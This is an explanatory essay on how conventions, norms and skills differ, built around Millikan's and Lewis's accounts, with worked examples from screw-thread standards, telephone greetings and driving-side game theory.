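# Conventions and norms: behaviour kept up by precedent, by function or by sanction

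## Three reasons a shared behaviour lasts

Conventions and norms are two of the main ways that members of a group come to behave alike. A convention, such as measuring in centimetres, is a behaviour that people copy at least partly because others have done it before. A norm is a standard of behaviour that lasts because people approve of those who meet it and disapprove of or punish those who do not. Plenty of shared behaviour is neither. For example, people learn skills from one another and keep the ones that work better than the alternatives they know of.

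Philosophers have long used convention to explain money, language, property and government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), David Hume gave the first systematic analysis of it in the eighteenth century, and the topic then received little attention until 1969, when David Lewis revived it by treating conventions as solutions to coordination problems. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, Ruth Garrett Millikan gives a simpler account, in which a convention is a pattern that people reproduce partly because of the weight of precedent. Sociologists, psychologists and computer scientists also study conventions, often using the same words for different things.

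### Hello, bread and litter

Someone who picks up a ringing telephone in an English-speaking country says "hello". *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) uses this as an example of a convention. The caller needs to hear something to know that a person is there and ready to talk, but almost any word would do, and speakers of other languages use other words. Early rivals included "Ahoy", which Alexander Graham Bell liked, according to *Early Telephone Etiquette*, while Thomas Edison liked "Hello". In a letter of August 1877, quoted by the New England Historical Society, Edison doubted that telephones would need a call bell, since a "Hello!" carries 10 to 20 feet. He was writing about how to signal a call on an open line, not how to answer one. Telephones got bells anyway, so any advantage the word had as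 a shout soon stopped mattering, but people kept saying it.

Some behaviours are passed on like conventions but last because they work. *Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical paper, gives the example of a parent who slices bread with a knife rather than a fork, and whose children do the same. The children got the habit from the parent, just as they might get the habit of saying "gesundheit" when someone sneezes. But the family keeps using the knife because it cuts bread well and a fork does not, while saying "gesundheit" has no comparable practical advantage.

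A person walking through a park may carry an empty wrapper even when there is no bin in sight and dropping it would be easier. Children learn this from adults too, but precedent alone seems too weak to explain it if the person would rather drop the wrapper. Leibo and colleagues hold that conventions by definition cannot inhibit behaviour that individuals otherwise favour, whereas norms can, because other people enforce them through approval and disapproval. The litter example is only an illustration, and it assumes the walker holds back because passers-by would glare or a warden would issue a fine. Some people, though, carry their wrappers simply because they hate litter.

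### What if things had been otherwise?

Counting how often people say hello, use bread knives or keep pavements clean would not show why each behaviour lasts. It helps to imagine removing precedent, function or sanction one at a time, leaving the other two in place, and to ask whether the behaviour would survive.

The *precedent test* is whether a person would have acted differently if others had. It comes from Millikan's notion of reproduction. In *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, Millikan (2021) says that a later act reproduces an earlier one if a different earlier act would have led to a correspondingly different later one. This condition alone is too broad. It includes cutting bread with a knife, because a child from a household that tore its bread would start out tearing it too. Millikan therefore adds that where a conventional pattern has a function, some differently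 shaped pattern would have served that function too if it were equally widespread. Leibo and colleagues also exclude patterns that people repeat only because they know no other method. The test therefore needs a person who knows both ways of doing the thing. Such a person would answer the telephone with whatever word everyone else used, but would not cut bread with a fork just because the neighbours did.

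In the *better-method test*, we suppose that people learn of a better way to do the job. Many would replace their bread knives with a cheap and safe slicing machine. A crisper word than "hello" would spread less easily, because its first user would gain little from it while callers still expected the old one. Everybody already knows that the easier way to get rid of a wrapper is to drop it, and people still refrain from littering.

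The *sanction test* is to imagine that all sanctions stopped, where a sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. The test is easy to misapply because not every unwelcome consequence of deviating is a sanction. A person who answered the telephone with "duck duck duck" would baffle the caller just as much if nobody minded. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, give the example of someone who walks on the wrong side of a busy pavement and keeps bumping into people. The bumps would continue even if nobody disapproved.

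| Behaviour | Others had done otherwise | A better method became known | All sanctions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "hello" on the telephone | Changes | Stays, unless others switch too | Stays |
| Cutting bread with a knife | Stays, given knowledge of both ways | Changes | Stays |
| Not dropping litter | Stays, as long as the disapproval stays | Stays | Weakens |

These answers are judgements about imagined situations, and the least certain is the entry for litter under precedent. For that entry, the reader has to imagine a town where everyone drops wrappers and everyone still glares at those who do. In a real town where littering had always been common, the glares would probably have faded, and people would litter freely. Precedent may therefore matter indirectly, because people learn from others what to disapprove of. Leibo and colleagues include this in their definition of a norm,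 which requires the pattern of sanctioning to be conventional too.

### One person's reason and the cause in a population

The reason one driver keeps to the right can differ from the reason drivers across the country do. Millikan observes that a person, or even everyone, might learn to drive on a given side solely as a skill for avoiding oncoming traffic. Each of these drivers would truthfully give a functional reason, safety. But safety does not explain why they all use the right rather than the left, since either side would be safe if everybody used it. They use the right because earlier drivers did, so the cause at the level of the population is precedent.

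Conversational distance is another of Millikan's examples. Cultures differ in how far apart people stand when they talk. When someone stands at the wrong distance, the other person moves, and the newcomer learns to stand where the other person stays put. Nobody needs to notice that there is a convention. The philosopher Tyler Burge, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religious principle, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge still counts their language as conventional, because it arose by historical accident and because they could have learned a different one, with comparable effort, that served roughly the same purpose. He meant this as an objection to Lewis, whose definition requires the participants to know that another regularity would have worked. Burge seems right that people can keep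 up a practice while being wrong about why it has the form it has.

The difference can also run the other way. A small child who cuts bread with a knife only because a parent does is following precedent, and has never considered a fork. Yet knives remain common because households that tried forks would find that they cut bread badly and switch back.

People often have several reasons at once for what they do. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1947) describes a civil servant who turns up at the office at a fixed time every day. Habit and self-interest may play a part, but the official also obeys the department's rules, partly to avoid the consequences of disobedience and partly out of a sense of duty. Weber adds that people very often do not know which kind of rule they are following, so the sociologist has to work out what typically sustains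 it. People's stated reasons are therefore useful evidence about those people but rather weak evidence about why the behaviour persists in the group, which is what the table above covers.

The cause of a behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same. Mellema and colleagues suggest that walkers in a pedestrian street may at first keep right out of habit. Once nearly everyone does so, keeping right becomes the easiest way to avoid collisions, and they call this stage a convention. Later, people may come to regard keeping right as the proper thing to do, which makes it a norm. Their example of this last stage is someone who keeps right on an empty street in the middle of the night. That walker could still be acting from habit, because Mellema and colleagues also describe habits as automatic and as continuing after their original purpose is gone. A complaint about someone who walked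 on the left at that hour would be better evidence of a norm.

### Payoffs, equilibria and coordination problems

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes part of this more exact. Suppose two people, A and B, want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's, but cannot talk beforehand. Neither cares which one, as long as they meet. A *payoff* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

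| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An *equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no one would gain by changing only their own action. If A and B are both at Luigi's and only one of them switches to Fabio's, that person's payoff falls from 1 to 0. So both at Luigi's is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so is both at Fabio's. If they are at different restaurants, either could raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by joining the other, so neither of those combinations is an equilibrium.

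In a *coordination problem*, people gain by making their actions fit together, and more than one way of doing so would work. The actions need not be identical. *Convention for One* gives the example of two dancers, who do well when one steps forward and the other steps back. The parties may also prefer different solutions. When a telephone call drops, each speaker may prefer that the other pay to call back, but both would rather pay than not talk at all.

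The payoffs give A and B no way to choose between two equally good equilibria, but the precedent of having met at Luigi's last week might. Once it does, the pattern is self-enforcing, meaning that each person has reason to keep it up given what the others do. *Social Conventions*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises a book by the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who describes such reasons as compliance-dependent because part of the reason for following the convention is that others follow it.

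With bread, suppose a clean slice is worth 1 and a mangled one 0. The knife gives each eater 1 whatever anybody else uses, so there is a single equilibrium and nothing to coordinate. With litter, suppose that dropping the wrapper saves an effort worth 1. Without sanctions, everyone gains by dropping it, whatever the others do. If disapproval takes 2 away from the litterer, dropping the wrapper leaves a person 1 worse off than carrying it, so carrying it becomes an equilibrium too. These numbers are invented for illustration. All three behaviours can be equilibria, so knowing that a behaviour is an equilibrium does not explain why it lasts. We also need to know where the payoffs come from and whether another equilibrium would have served as well.

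### Competing uses of "convention" and "norm"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman called the words "convention" and "conventional" "flagrantly and intricately ambiguous", and the trouble extends to "norm".

Weber uses his terms in nearly the opposite way from what philosophers after Lewis would expect. For Weber, a "convention" is an order, or set of rules that people treat as binding, whose violation would probably meet with fairly general and noticeable disapproval within the group. "Law" differs in having a special group of people who enforce it. Convention can still be harsh without such a group, Weber notes, since an informal boycott can hurt more than any legal penalty. Behaviour without external sanctions, such as eating the usual sort of breakfast, is "custom". Weber also separates out regularities that rest on self-interest alone. Furniture movers, for example, advertise when many leases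 are about to expire, and they don't need a tradition or a rule to make them do it.

In developmental psychology, "conventional" contrasts with "moral". Elliot Turiel and his collaborators asked children about misdeeds such as hitting another child, wearing pajamas to school or calling a teacher by her first name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* reports that children typically judged both kinds of misdeed to be wrong. They said that hitting would be wrong even if the rules allowed it, but that wearing pajamas was wrong only because of the school's authority, and not in other places. Most children drew the distinction by their fourth birthday. This is solid evidence that children distinguish between kinds of rule, but it doesn't directly address the difference between precedent and sanction, because a dress code that teachers enforce has sanctions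 behind it. This research makes almost no use of the literature that followed Lewis.

Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, or groups of interacting programs, often use "convention" and "norm" interchangeably. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) note that norms are generally understood as conventions with added social regulation or the threat of sanction, but treat the terms as interchangeable for their purposes. In their simulation, each ordinary agent adopts whichever of two states has been more common among its neighbours, and no agent punishes another. They place this work in a tradition in which a norm has "emerged" once enough agents follow it. Other researchers in the field use "norm" for explicit rules enforced by sanctions, institutions or authorities. Mellema and colleagues distinguish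 habits, conventions and several types of norm, though they allow that more than one of these can govern the same behaviour.

In this report, a shared behaviour is a convention if precedent keeps it going, a norm if sanctions do, and a skill if it lasts because it works better than the alternatives. By these definitions, Weber's "conventions" and Turiel's dress rules are norms, and the state that spreads among Shymanski and colleagues' agents is a convention. A single act can involve more than one of these causes. Weber lists the usual forms of greeting among the things that a group expects of its members and treats as binding. Someone who answered the telephone in silence might well seem rude, so a norm may require a greeting, but the word is "hello" because of precedent.

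## Conventions as patterns copied from precedent, with nuts and bolts as the example

Explaining "hello" by precedent relies on a definition of convention that Millikan published in 1998. *Language Conventions Made Simple* appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* that April, and *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts* appeared the same year in a book about the philosopher Peter Strawson. Both papers are mainly about language, but the definition is easier to follow in a case without words, such as one of Millikan's examples, a nut and the bolt it fits.

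### Two conditions

Millikan sets two conditions for a convention: people reproduce the pattern, and it spreads partly through the weight of precedent. To count as a reproduction, a copy need only vary with its original "along certain dimensions", since no copy matches its original in every respect.

A boy who learns to shake hands from his uncle, for example, uses his right hand, but would have used his left if his uncle had. He copies only the choice of hand, not his uncle's limp grip.

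On this definition, an act is conventional because it was copied from earlier acts, whatever it looks like. In Millikan's example, Susan wears black to a funeral, as convention has it. If she does so by chance, perhaps because nothing else was clean, she has not followed the convention. People raise a hand both to vote and to ask to speak, and a particular raised hand belongs to the convention whose earlier instances it was copied from.

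Each condition excludes cases that the other would allow. Amitabha Mukerjee's (2013) reading notes on *Language: A Biological Model*, where Millikan reprinted the first paper, repeat her example of buttoning a shirt. If starting at the top is quickest, people may all discover this for themselves and so behave alike without copying anyone. The bread knife meets the copying condition but fails the other, because people keep it for the way it cuts.

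Millikan gives birdsong as an example of something arbitrary but not conventional. Mukerjee objects that male cowbirds from North Carolina can learn the songs of Texas cowbirds. This seems to challenge the example more than the definition. If cowbirds copy songs from one another, and a different song would have served them just as well, their songs may simply be conventions.

### Imitating, instructing and fitting

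The most obvious way to reproduce a pattern is to watch somebody and do the same, but people can also reproduce a pattern they have never seen. In another of Millikan's examples, Johnny's mother tells him to put his letter in the mailbox and raise the flag on the box. The mail carrier sees the flag, takes the letter and lowers the flag. Johnny has carried out the first half of the convention just by following his mother's instructions. If the custom had been to tie a ribbon to the box, she would have told him to do that, so his act still depends on earlier ones in the way that reproduction requires.

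The carrier's half of this routine looks nothing like Johnny's, but the two have to fit. Millikan calls it *counterpart reproduction* when one part of a pattern takes its shape from another part that it must fit. In traditional ballroom dancing, for example, the man and the woman take different positions that fit each other.

Conversational distance also spreads by fitting, since newcomers adjust to the way other people move. Millikan describes this as learning a skill, which need not involve imitating anyone. Even so, newcomers would have learned a shorter distance in a society whose members stood closer together, and that is enough for the distance to count as reproduced. The example works better as an illustration than as an established fact, because researchers who have measured how far apart people stand have not settled whether these distances are conventional.

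### A nut and its bolt

A bolt has a ridge, called a thread, that winds around its shaft, and the nut has a matching groove inside its hole. Neither is a copy of the other in the ordinary sense, since one is a rod and the other a ring. But suppose a machinist measures some old bolts and cuts nuts to fit them. If the turns of the ridge had been closer together, the turns of the groove would have been too, so by Millikan's definition the nuts reproduce the bolts in diameter and spacing. Somebody may later cut new bolts to fit these nuts, which would pass the pattern on again.

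A relation between two parts is passed on in this way. Similarly, Millikan says that the shape of chess pieces does not matter as long as they stand in the right relations to one another. In a footnote she recalls that the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars once suggested playing chess with Cadillacs and Volkswagens, moving them from one Texas county to another. Nuts and bolts allow less freedom because they have to touch.

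Fitting also keeps copies closer to the original. Millikan, quoted by Mukerjee, writes that "the need to fit counterparts retards drift". Suppose each smith copies the previous smith's bolt with a random error of about 0.01 millimetres in diameter. The errors partly cancel, so after *n* copies the diameter typically differs from the original by about 0.01 × √*n* millimetres. The difference is about 0.1 millimetres after 100 copies, and it keeps growing.

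Suppose that the smiths' customers already own nuts. A bolt that is, say, 0.1 millimetres too thick may not fit them, so the customer sends it back and nobody copies it. Errors therefore build up more slowly when a part has to fit something, but they can still build up. As old nuts wear out, smiths may cut new ones to fit slightly oversized bolts, and nuts and bolts can drift together from their original sizes. If every smith copied the same master gauge, errors would no longer accumulate from one copy to the next.

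### A century of screw threads

In the early nineteenth century, workshops cut threads to their own dimensions, so someone who lost a bolt from a machine might have to get another from its maker. In 1841 the English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth proposed a common standard, with dimensions close to the averages of bolts he had collected from workshops around England. The American toolmaker William Sellers proposed a different standard in 1864, arguing that his thread was easier to make and to check. American industry adopted Sellers's thread, while British industry kept Whitworth's.

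| | Whitworth (1841) | Sellers (1864) | Unified (1948) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the sides of the thread | 55° | 60° | 60° |
| Tops and bottoms of the ridges | Rounded | Flat | Flat or rounded |
| Turns per inch, half-inch bolt (coarse) | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Turns per inch, three-quarter-inch bolt (coarse) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A half-inch nut from one system jams on a half-inch bolt from the other long before it is fully on. A nut half an inch thick has room for 6 turns of Whitworth's thread or 6½ of Sellers's, so by the far side of the nut the ridges of one would be half a turn out of step with the grooves of the other. Three-quarter-inch bolts have the same number of turns per inch in both systems, but the thread angles differ, so mismatched parts may go together but fit badly.

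During the Second World War, British and American forces shared much of their equipment but often could not use each other's bolts. The Packard company in Detroit had to cut British threads to build the British Rolls-Royce Merlin aircraft engine under licence. In 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on the Unified thread.

Engineering partly determined the spacing of screw threads. Deep, widely spaced ridges leave less metal in the core of a bolt, and very fine ones are easy to damage. These limits rule out three turns to the inch on a half-inch bolt, but they don't settle the choice between 12 and 13. British engineers built ships and locomotives with 12 for about a century while American engineers used 13, which is strong evidence that either number works.

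Once each country had its own stock of bolts, cutting tools and gauges, a workshop had good reason to cut threads that fit what its customers already owned. The existing stock probably influenced the 1948 agreement too. Unified nuts fit existing American bolts of the same size and number of turns, and American industry was by then much larger than British industry, so a return to Whitworth's thread would have left far more old bolts without new nuts to fit them. Function and precedent may both explain the Unified thread's 60-degree angle, since Sellers had argued for that angle on its merits.

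The screw that holds a camera to a tripod is a smaller example. It is usually a quarter of an inch thick with 20 turns to the inch, even for cameras from Japan, which uses the metric system. A metric thread would hold the camera just as well, but it would not fit the tripods people already have.

Nearly all threads also tighten clockwise, although a mirror-image thread would be just as strong. The left pedal of a bicycle is an exception. Riding would tend to unscrew an ordinary thread there, so makers use one that tightens anticlockwise.

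The Unified thread began with a signed agreement, so it may not have been a convention from the start. Millikan distinguishes between patterns that people copy from earlier instances and patterns that they follow only because a law or regulation prescribes them, such as the procedure for becoming a US citizen. By that standard, the first British factory to cut Unified threads from the published tables was following a regulation, while a repair shop that later cuts a nut to fit a Unified bolt is reproducing a pattern. Millikan finds no sharp line between the two. Marriage ceremonies fall somewhere in between, because people mostly copy them but the law partly prescribes them. The thread tables do too, since many of their numbers came from earlier American bolts.

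### Centimetres and rulers

Leibo and colleagues give the centimetre as another case of counterpart reproduction, because measuring in centimetres spread together with rulers marked in centimetres. People who own such rulers report lengths in centimetres, and people who need to use those lengths get rulers to match. People have reason to keep to the usual unit because lengths given in it are easiest to compare with the many measurements others have already taken.

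Function sets loose limits on units, as it does on threads. A unit as long as a street would be inconvenient for a carpenter. Within those limits no unit is more correct than another, and a table 80 centimetres long is also about 31.5 inches long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician Henri Poincaré compared choosing axioms for physical space to choosing a measuring standard such as the metric system, and thought that the axioms were neither true nor false. Philosophers have attacked his view of geometry, but few would dispute the point about units.

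Mismatched units cause less trouble than mismatched threads. A carpenter can convert plans from inches to centimetres by multiplying by 2.54, but a half-inch Whitworth nut will not fit a Sellers bolt. This may be partly why old units can survive beside new ones. Many people in Britain still give their height in feet and inches, though schools teach the metric system.

### What the definition does not require

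These two conditions are much weaker than Lewis's. As *Convention for One* notes, his full definition also requires widespread adherence and common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows what the others do, knows that the others know it, and so on. Millikan requires neither, and she also denies that conventions have to be rules or coordinate anybody.

A convention can survive even if most people ignore it. Handing out cigars after the birth of a son is conventional, though plenty of fathers don't do it. Matczak (2022), in *Ruth G. Millikan's Conventionalism and Law*, quotes Millikan's argument that a convention in which one person leads and another responds, such as making and granting a request, only has to succeed often enough to be worth repeating. She compares it to a cat that catches one mouse in ten pounces and a beggar who gets a quarter from one passer-by in ten, both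 of whom have reason to carry on. Whitworth's thread survives in a similar way among restorers of old British motorcycles, although few other people cut it. Matczak allows that conventions such as those of traffic, where people have to act without waiting to see what others do, may need nearly everyone to conform.

Following a convention does not mean obeying a rule, either. The machinist with the box of old bolts needs only a bolt to measure. If there are conventional rules, Millikan says, they "describe conventional patterns; they do not prescribe them". Matczak develops this using the philosopher François Recanati's idea that people deal with a new case by comparing it as a whole with earlier ones. His legal example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a man had murdered someone whose will named him as a beneficiary. One judge held that the will was effective because it met the statute's requirements.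 Another thought that the murder made the case too different from earlier ones. Both could point to the same history of wills, so precedent can guide people without determining exactly what they should do next.

Participants also don't need to know much about what other people think. Moore (2012), in *Imitation and conventional communication*, observes that if language is conventional, infants must take part in conventions to learn their first words. Moore argues that they can learn these conventions by imitation, and that accounts in Lewis's tradition make the requirements too demanding. A small child can copy a word without having any view about what everyone else knows.

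*Conventions and belief-desire psychology*, a commentary on Millikan's work, objects that she gives beliefs and desires too small a part in how people predict one another, and that she underestimates how far the interests of speakers and hearers diverge. This is a more serious problem for speech than for bolts, because a listener who suspects a lie has to think about what the speaker wants, whereas a machinist can test a nut by trying it on the bolt. But the objection does not clearly affect the definition of convention. Listeners may have to guess at a speaker's motives before they believe a sentence, while still relying on precedent for what its words mean.

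Finally, the definition does not require coordination. Leibo and colleagues mention decorating for Christmas in red and green, which people do because others do it and everyone therefore recognises the colours. Matczak adds that conventions of fashion can show status, respect or membership of a group. Some fashions do seem to involve coordination, since black clothes show respect at a funeral only if the other mourners read them that way. But coordination would not account for every convention, because Millikan also includes patterns that people copy for no purpose.

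### How much precedent is "partly"?

If any influence of precedent were enough, nearly all learned behaviour would be conventional, including cutting bread with a knife, since few people would have invented the bread knife on their own. Leibo and colleagues use a stronger word than Millikan's "partly", calling a pattern conventional only if people reproduce it *mainly* because others do. This excludes more cases, but people can still disagree about which patterns qualify.

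Much of the difficulty disappears if we take one feature at a time. Millikan says that an act is conventional under a description, meaning that some aspect of it comes from precedent, though others may not. The question of how conventional a bolt is has no good answer, because its features have different explanations. It has a thread because threads hold things together, and a half-inch bolt has around a dozen turns to the inch for strength, but precedent explains why a new American one has 13 and not 12. Similarly, people have practical reasons to eat hot food with some tool, but precedent has a lot to do with why they use forks in some countries and chopsticks in others.

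A few features remain mixed even then. The 60-degree angle is one, and Millikan also treats the techniques of different violin schools as borderline. For such cases it may help to ask how much better an alternative would have to be before people adopted it. Suppose a new thread makes every joint 5 per cent stronger, and retooling for it would cost two factories the same amount. The first factory makes sealed machines that nobody else repairs and cuts all its own nuts and bolts, so it might well switch. The second sells loose bolts to the public and probably would not switch, because its customers already own nuts. The difference between the two gives a rough idea of how much weight precedent has. It does not show where convention begins, and Millikan accepts that the boundary is not sharp.

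### How a convention can have a function

Many conventions are useful, and Millikan thinks that these have functions of their own, which she calls *proper functions*. Roughly, as she explains in *The Language–Thought Partnership* (2001), a thing's proper function is whatever its predecessors did that helps to explain why the copying continued. The proper function of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts that did so helped animals to survive and produce offspring with hearts. According to *Millikan, Meaning, and Minimalism*, she likewise analyses the meaning of a term through the function that has kept it in use. People go on shouting "Fire!", for instance, because it gets others to run from fires.

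A screw thread can be useful and still meet the second condition. Its function explains why people use some thread rather than going back to wooden pegs, but they keep using this particular thread, when another would have worked as well, because of precedent. In this respect the thread is like "hello" and unlike the bread knife, whose function explains both why people use a tool and why that tool is not a fork.

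The two halves of a pattern can also give each other their functions. Millikan compares speakers and hearers to birds of one species, whose song and response to it have evolved to suit each other, except that in people the fit comes from learning rather than natural selection. Speakers keep giving instructions because hearers sometimes follow them, and hearers keep following them because they often benefit, even if the only reward is pleasing the speaker. Neither habit would last long without the other, just as there would be little point in making nuts if nobody made bolts.

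Some conventions have no function. Millikan warns that people imitate many patterns blindly, and that useful conventions shade into mere habit or into pageantry.

Matczak puts more weight on function than this. He says that for Lewis, conventions work because people follow them, while for Millikan, people follow them because they work. His subject is law, where critics had denied that law rests on convention on the grounds that officials do not accept legal rules merely because other officials do. This objection fails if people follow conventions for their benefits. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls the article "intriguing and important", but notes that accepting it would mean rejecting theories on which at least two prominent legal philosophers built their accounts of law.

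Matczak explains how conventions change by comparing departures from them to mutations. Most are never copied, but an improvement spreads because it does the job better. The Unified thread came from a committee rather than a chance departure, but the reason for it was similar. Whitworth's thread held a British machine together as well in 1948 as it had in 1848, but it had become less useful because British machines now had to share spare parts with American ones.

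However, Matczak goes too far when he says that other people doing something is no longer a compelling argument for doing the same. A nut with 13 turns to the inch works because earlier machinists cut bolts with 13 turns to the inch, so anyone who chooses the nut "because it works" is relying on what other people did. His reading also cannot explain the patterns that people copy blindly, since those people have no benefit to guide them. "Because they work" explains well why people keep some way of fastening machines or raising the alarm, but when several ways would work equally well, precedent is needed to explain which one they use.

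## Conventions as solutions to coordination problems, with driving as the example

A driver coming round a bend has to choose a side of the road before seeing who is coming the other way. In *The Economics of Convention*, the economist Peyton Young (1996) imagines how inconvenient it would be if two drivers had to get out and negotiate every time they met. They don't have to, because each expects the other to keep to the usual side.

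David Lewis based his account of convention on expectations like these. His book *Convention* (1969) begins with eleven coordination problems, including choosing a lane on a winding two-lane road. Drivers care little which lane they use, as long as the others make the same choice. For Lewis, a convention is roughly a regularity in behaviour that solves such a problem each time it comes up. In Millikan's definition, people follow precedent, and Lewis adds a reason why each of them would want to.

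### Lewis's definition clause by clause

Lewis gave his full definition of convention in 1969 and revised it in 1975. The table applies both versions to driving on the right. The first column follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on convention, and the second adapts another article in the same encyclopedia, which states the 1975 version for language.

| Clause | 1969 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
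| Regularity | Everyone keeps right | Everyone keeps right |
| Expectation | Everyone expects everyone else to keep right | Everyone believes that the others keep right |
| Motive | Drivers have roughly the same preferences about who drives where | That belief gives each driver a good reason to keep right |
| Preference for conformity | Each prefers that everyone keep right, if at least all but one do | Drivers prefer that all keep right rather than nearly all |
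| Alternative | Each would prefer that everyone keep left, if at least all but one did | Keeping left could have met the two conditions above |
| Common knowledge | Everyone knows all this, knows that the others know it, and so on | The same |

The first clause is stricter than Lewis wanted, and he eventually allowed occasional exceptions, so one drunk driver on the wrong side of the road does not end the convention.

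The expectations come from experience. Lewis says that he has travelled widely by car in the United States, and that all of the many drivers he has seen kept right. He cannot name a particular occasion, but he can infer that almost everyone there keeps right, and that the stranger driving towards him has seen much the same, even if they have never seen the same cars. Drivers keep right because they expect others to, and each trip on which others do so strengthens that expectation.

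In an equilibrium, no driver would gain by changing sides alone. Lewis's preference clause also requires that each driver want the others to conform. He illustrates the difference with a party where many guests want to dress like the majority but also want a badly dressed minority to sneer at. If they all dress alike, they are in equilibrium because nobody regrets their own clothes, but the nasty ones wish that a few enemies had dressed differently. Lewis does not count this as a convention. Driving on the same side meets his requirement because hardly anyone wants to meet a car on the wrong side.

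The clause about an alternative makes conventions arbitrary. Everyone in the United States breathes, but breathing is not a convention because nobody could choose another regularity instead. In *David Lewis on Convention*, Lepore and Stone add the case of honeybees, which dance to signal the direction of nectar. A different dance would have worked as well had bees evolved differently. But individual bees may be unable to dance in any other way, in which case Lewis's definition would not seem to cover them. Drivers, however, can learn to drive on either side of the road.

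The philosopher Seumas Miller doubts that every convention needs such an alternative. In a story from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, while each can catch a hare alone, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. Miller thinks that hunting stags together could be a convention even though hunting hares could not, because a hare hunter does equally well whatever the others do and so has no reason to want them to hunt hares too. Lewis had listed catching rabbits as a convention under his first, rough definition, because nobody gains by chasing a stag alone. His fuller definition seems to support Miller's view of hares. That makes the requirement of an alternative look too strong for stag hunting, but not for driving, where people who drive on the left would want others to do the same just as much as people who drive on the right.

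The common knowledge clause is the hardest to justify. Suppose Ann has always seen Bob keep right, but thinks he expects her to keep left. She then has to worry that he will move left to match her. She can be only as sure of what he will do as she is of what he expects. Common knowledge rules out this kind of doubt at every level of expectations about expectations. Real drivers may never reason past the first level or two, which is why several critics have attacked the clause.

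Lewis changed the definition in 1975 because he wanted to say that speakers of a language have a convention of telling the truth in it and believing what they hear. But believing something is not an action that people choose because they prefer it. In the later version, the expectation that others conform has to give each person a good *reason* to conform, which may be a reason for acting or for believing. The change makes little difference for drivers.

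### Two fifths of the drivers

Lewis says that a driver should follow the majority and may drive on either side if the others are about equally divided. That is right if the two sides are equally good. Suppose instead that keeping right is better, perhaps because most of the cars have the steering wheel on the left, which gives the driver a clearer view when overtaking. When two cars meet, each driver gets a payoff of 3 if both keep right, 2 if both keep left and 0 if they choose different sides.

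Let *p* be the share of drivers who keep right. The expected payoff is 3*p* for a driver who keeps right and 2(1 − *p*) for one who keeps left. Keeping right is better when 3*p* > 2 − 2*p*, that is, when *p* is more than 2/5.

| Share keeping right | Keeping right pays | Keeping left pays | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
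| 60% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria. If everyone keeps left, a driver who alone switches to the right sees their payoff fall from 2 to 0, even though all drivers would be better off if everyone kept right. The worse convention can therefore last as long as drivers decide individually.

The last column shows why a gradual change is also unattractive. The average payoff falls from 2 to a low of 1.2, where driving on either side gives the same payoff, and only then rises. If a country let its drivers switch a few at a time, driving conditions would get worse before they got better.

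A payoff of 0 also understates the harm of a head-on collision. If a mismatch instead has a payoff of −100 for each driver, the expected payoff is 3*p* − 100(1 − *p*) for keeping right and 2(1 − *p*) − 100*p* for keeping left. The threshold then rises from 40 per cent to 102/205, or just under 50 per cent. As a mismatch becomes more dangerous, the slight advantage of one side matters less, and drivers come closer to following the majority, as Lewis advises.

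### How one side wins

The threshold determines a driver's best choice once the others have more or less settled on a side, but it doesn't explain how they settled. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) shows that a population can settle on a convention without common knowledge and with little rationality. In the model, many players repeatedly play a coordination game. Each chooses the best reply to incomplete information about what others did in the past, but players occasionally make mistakes. If mistakes are rare enough, the population typically spends almost all of its time in one particular equilibrium over the long run.

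A small example with the payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 illustrates why. Suppose each driver chooses a side based on the last seven cars that they or their acquaintances met, and takes the wrong side by mistake once in 100 meetings. When everybody keeps left, three mistakes close together could start a change. Drivers who hear of three cars on the right and four on the left expect 9/7 from keeping right and 8/7 from keeping left, so they move to the right, and others then hear about them. When everybody keeps right, starting a change to the left takes five mistakes. The chance of three mistakes in a row is one in a million, and of five, one in ten billion. Over a very long time, the population will therefore change to the right far more easily than it changes back, and will spend nearly all its time there.

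With the same numbers, a bad convention can last a long time, since even the easier change needs a one-in-a-million run of errors. If the penalty for a collision is 100, it takes four mistakes to leave either side, so with such short memories the better side loses its advantage and chance determines which side people drive on.

Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes what such models predict. He uses "social norm" for any pattern that people want to follow when they expect others to follow it, so the term covers what Lewis calls conventions. These patterns last a long time even when conditions change, and they tend to shift suddenly when they do shift, because each person who switches makes switching more attractive to the next. Groups that have little contact with one another can settle on different patterns for no deep reason. This fits the map of driving sides fairly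 well. Britain, an island, keeps left, while the countries across the Channel keep right. Until 1938, some Austrian provinces drove on the left and others on the right.

In 1996 Young also used the history of European driving to illustrate the theory. His model seems best suited to the age of carts, when two drivers who met on the same side could stop and sort it out, and a mistake did little harm. It suits modern roads less well, because no country with fast traffic could wait for the convention to change through enough people driving on the wrong side by accident.

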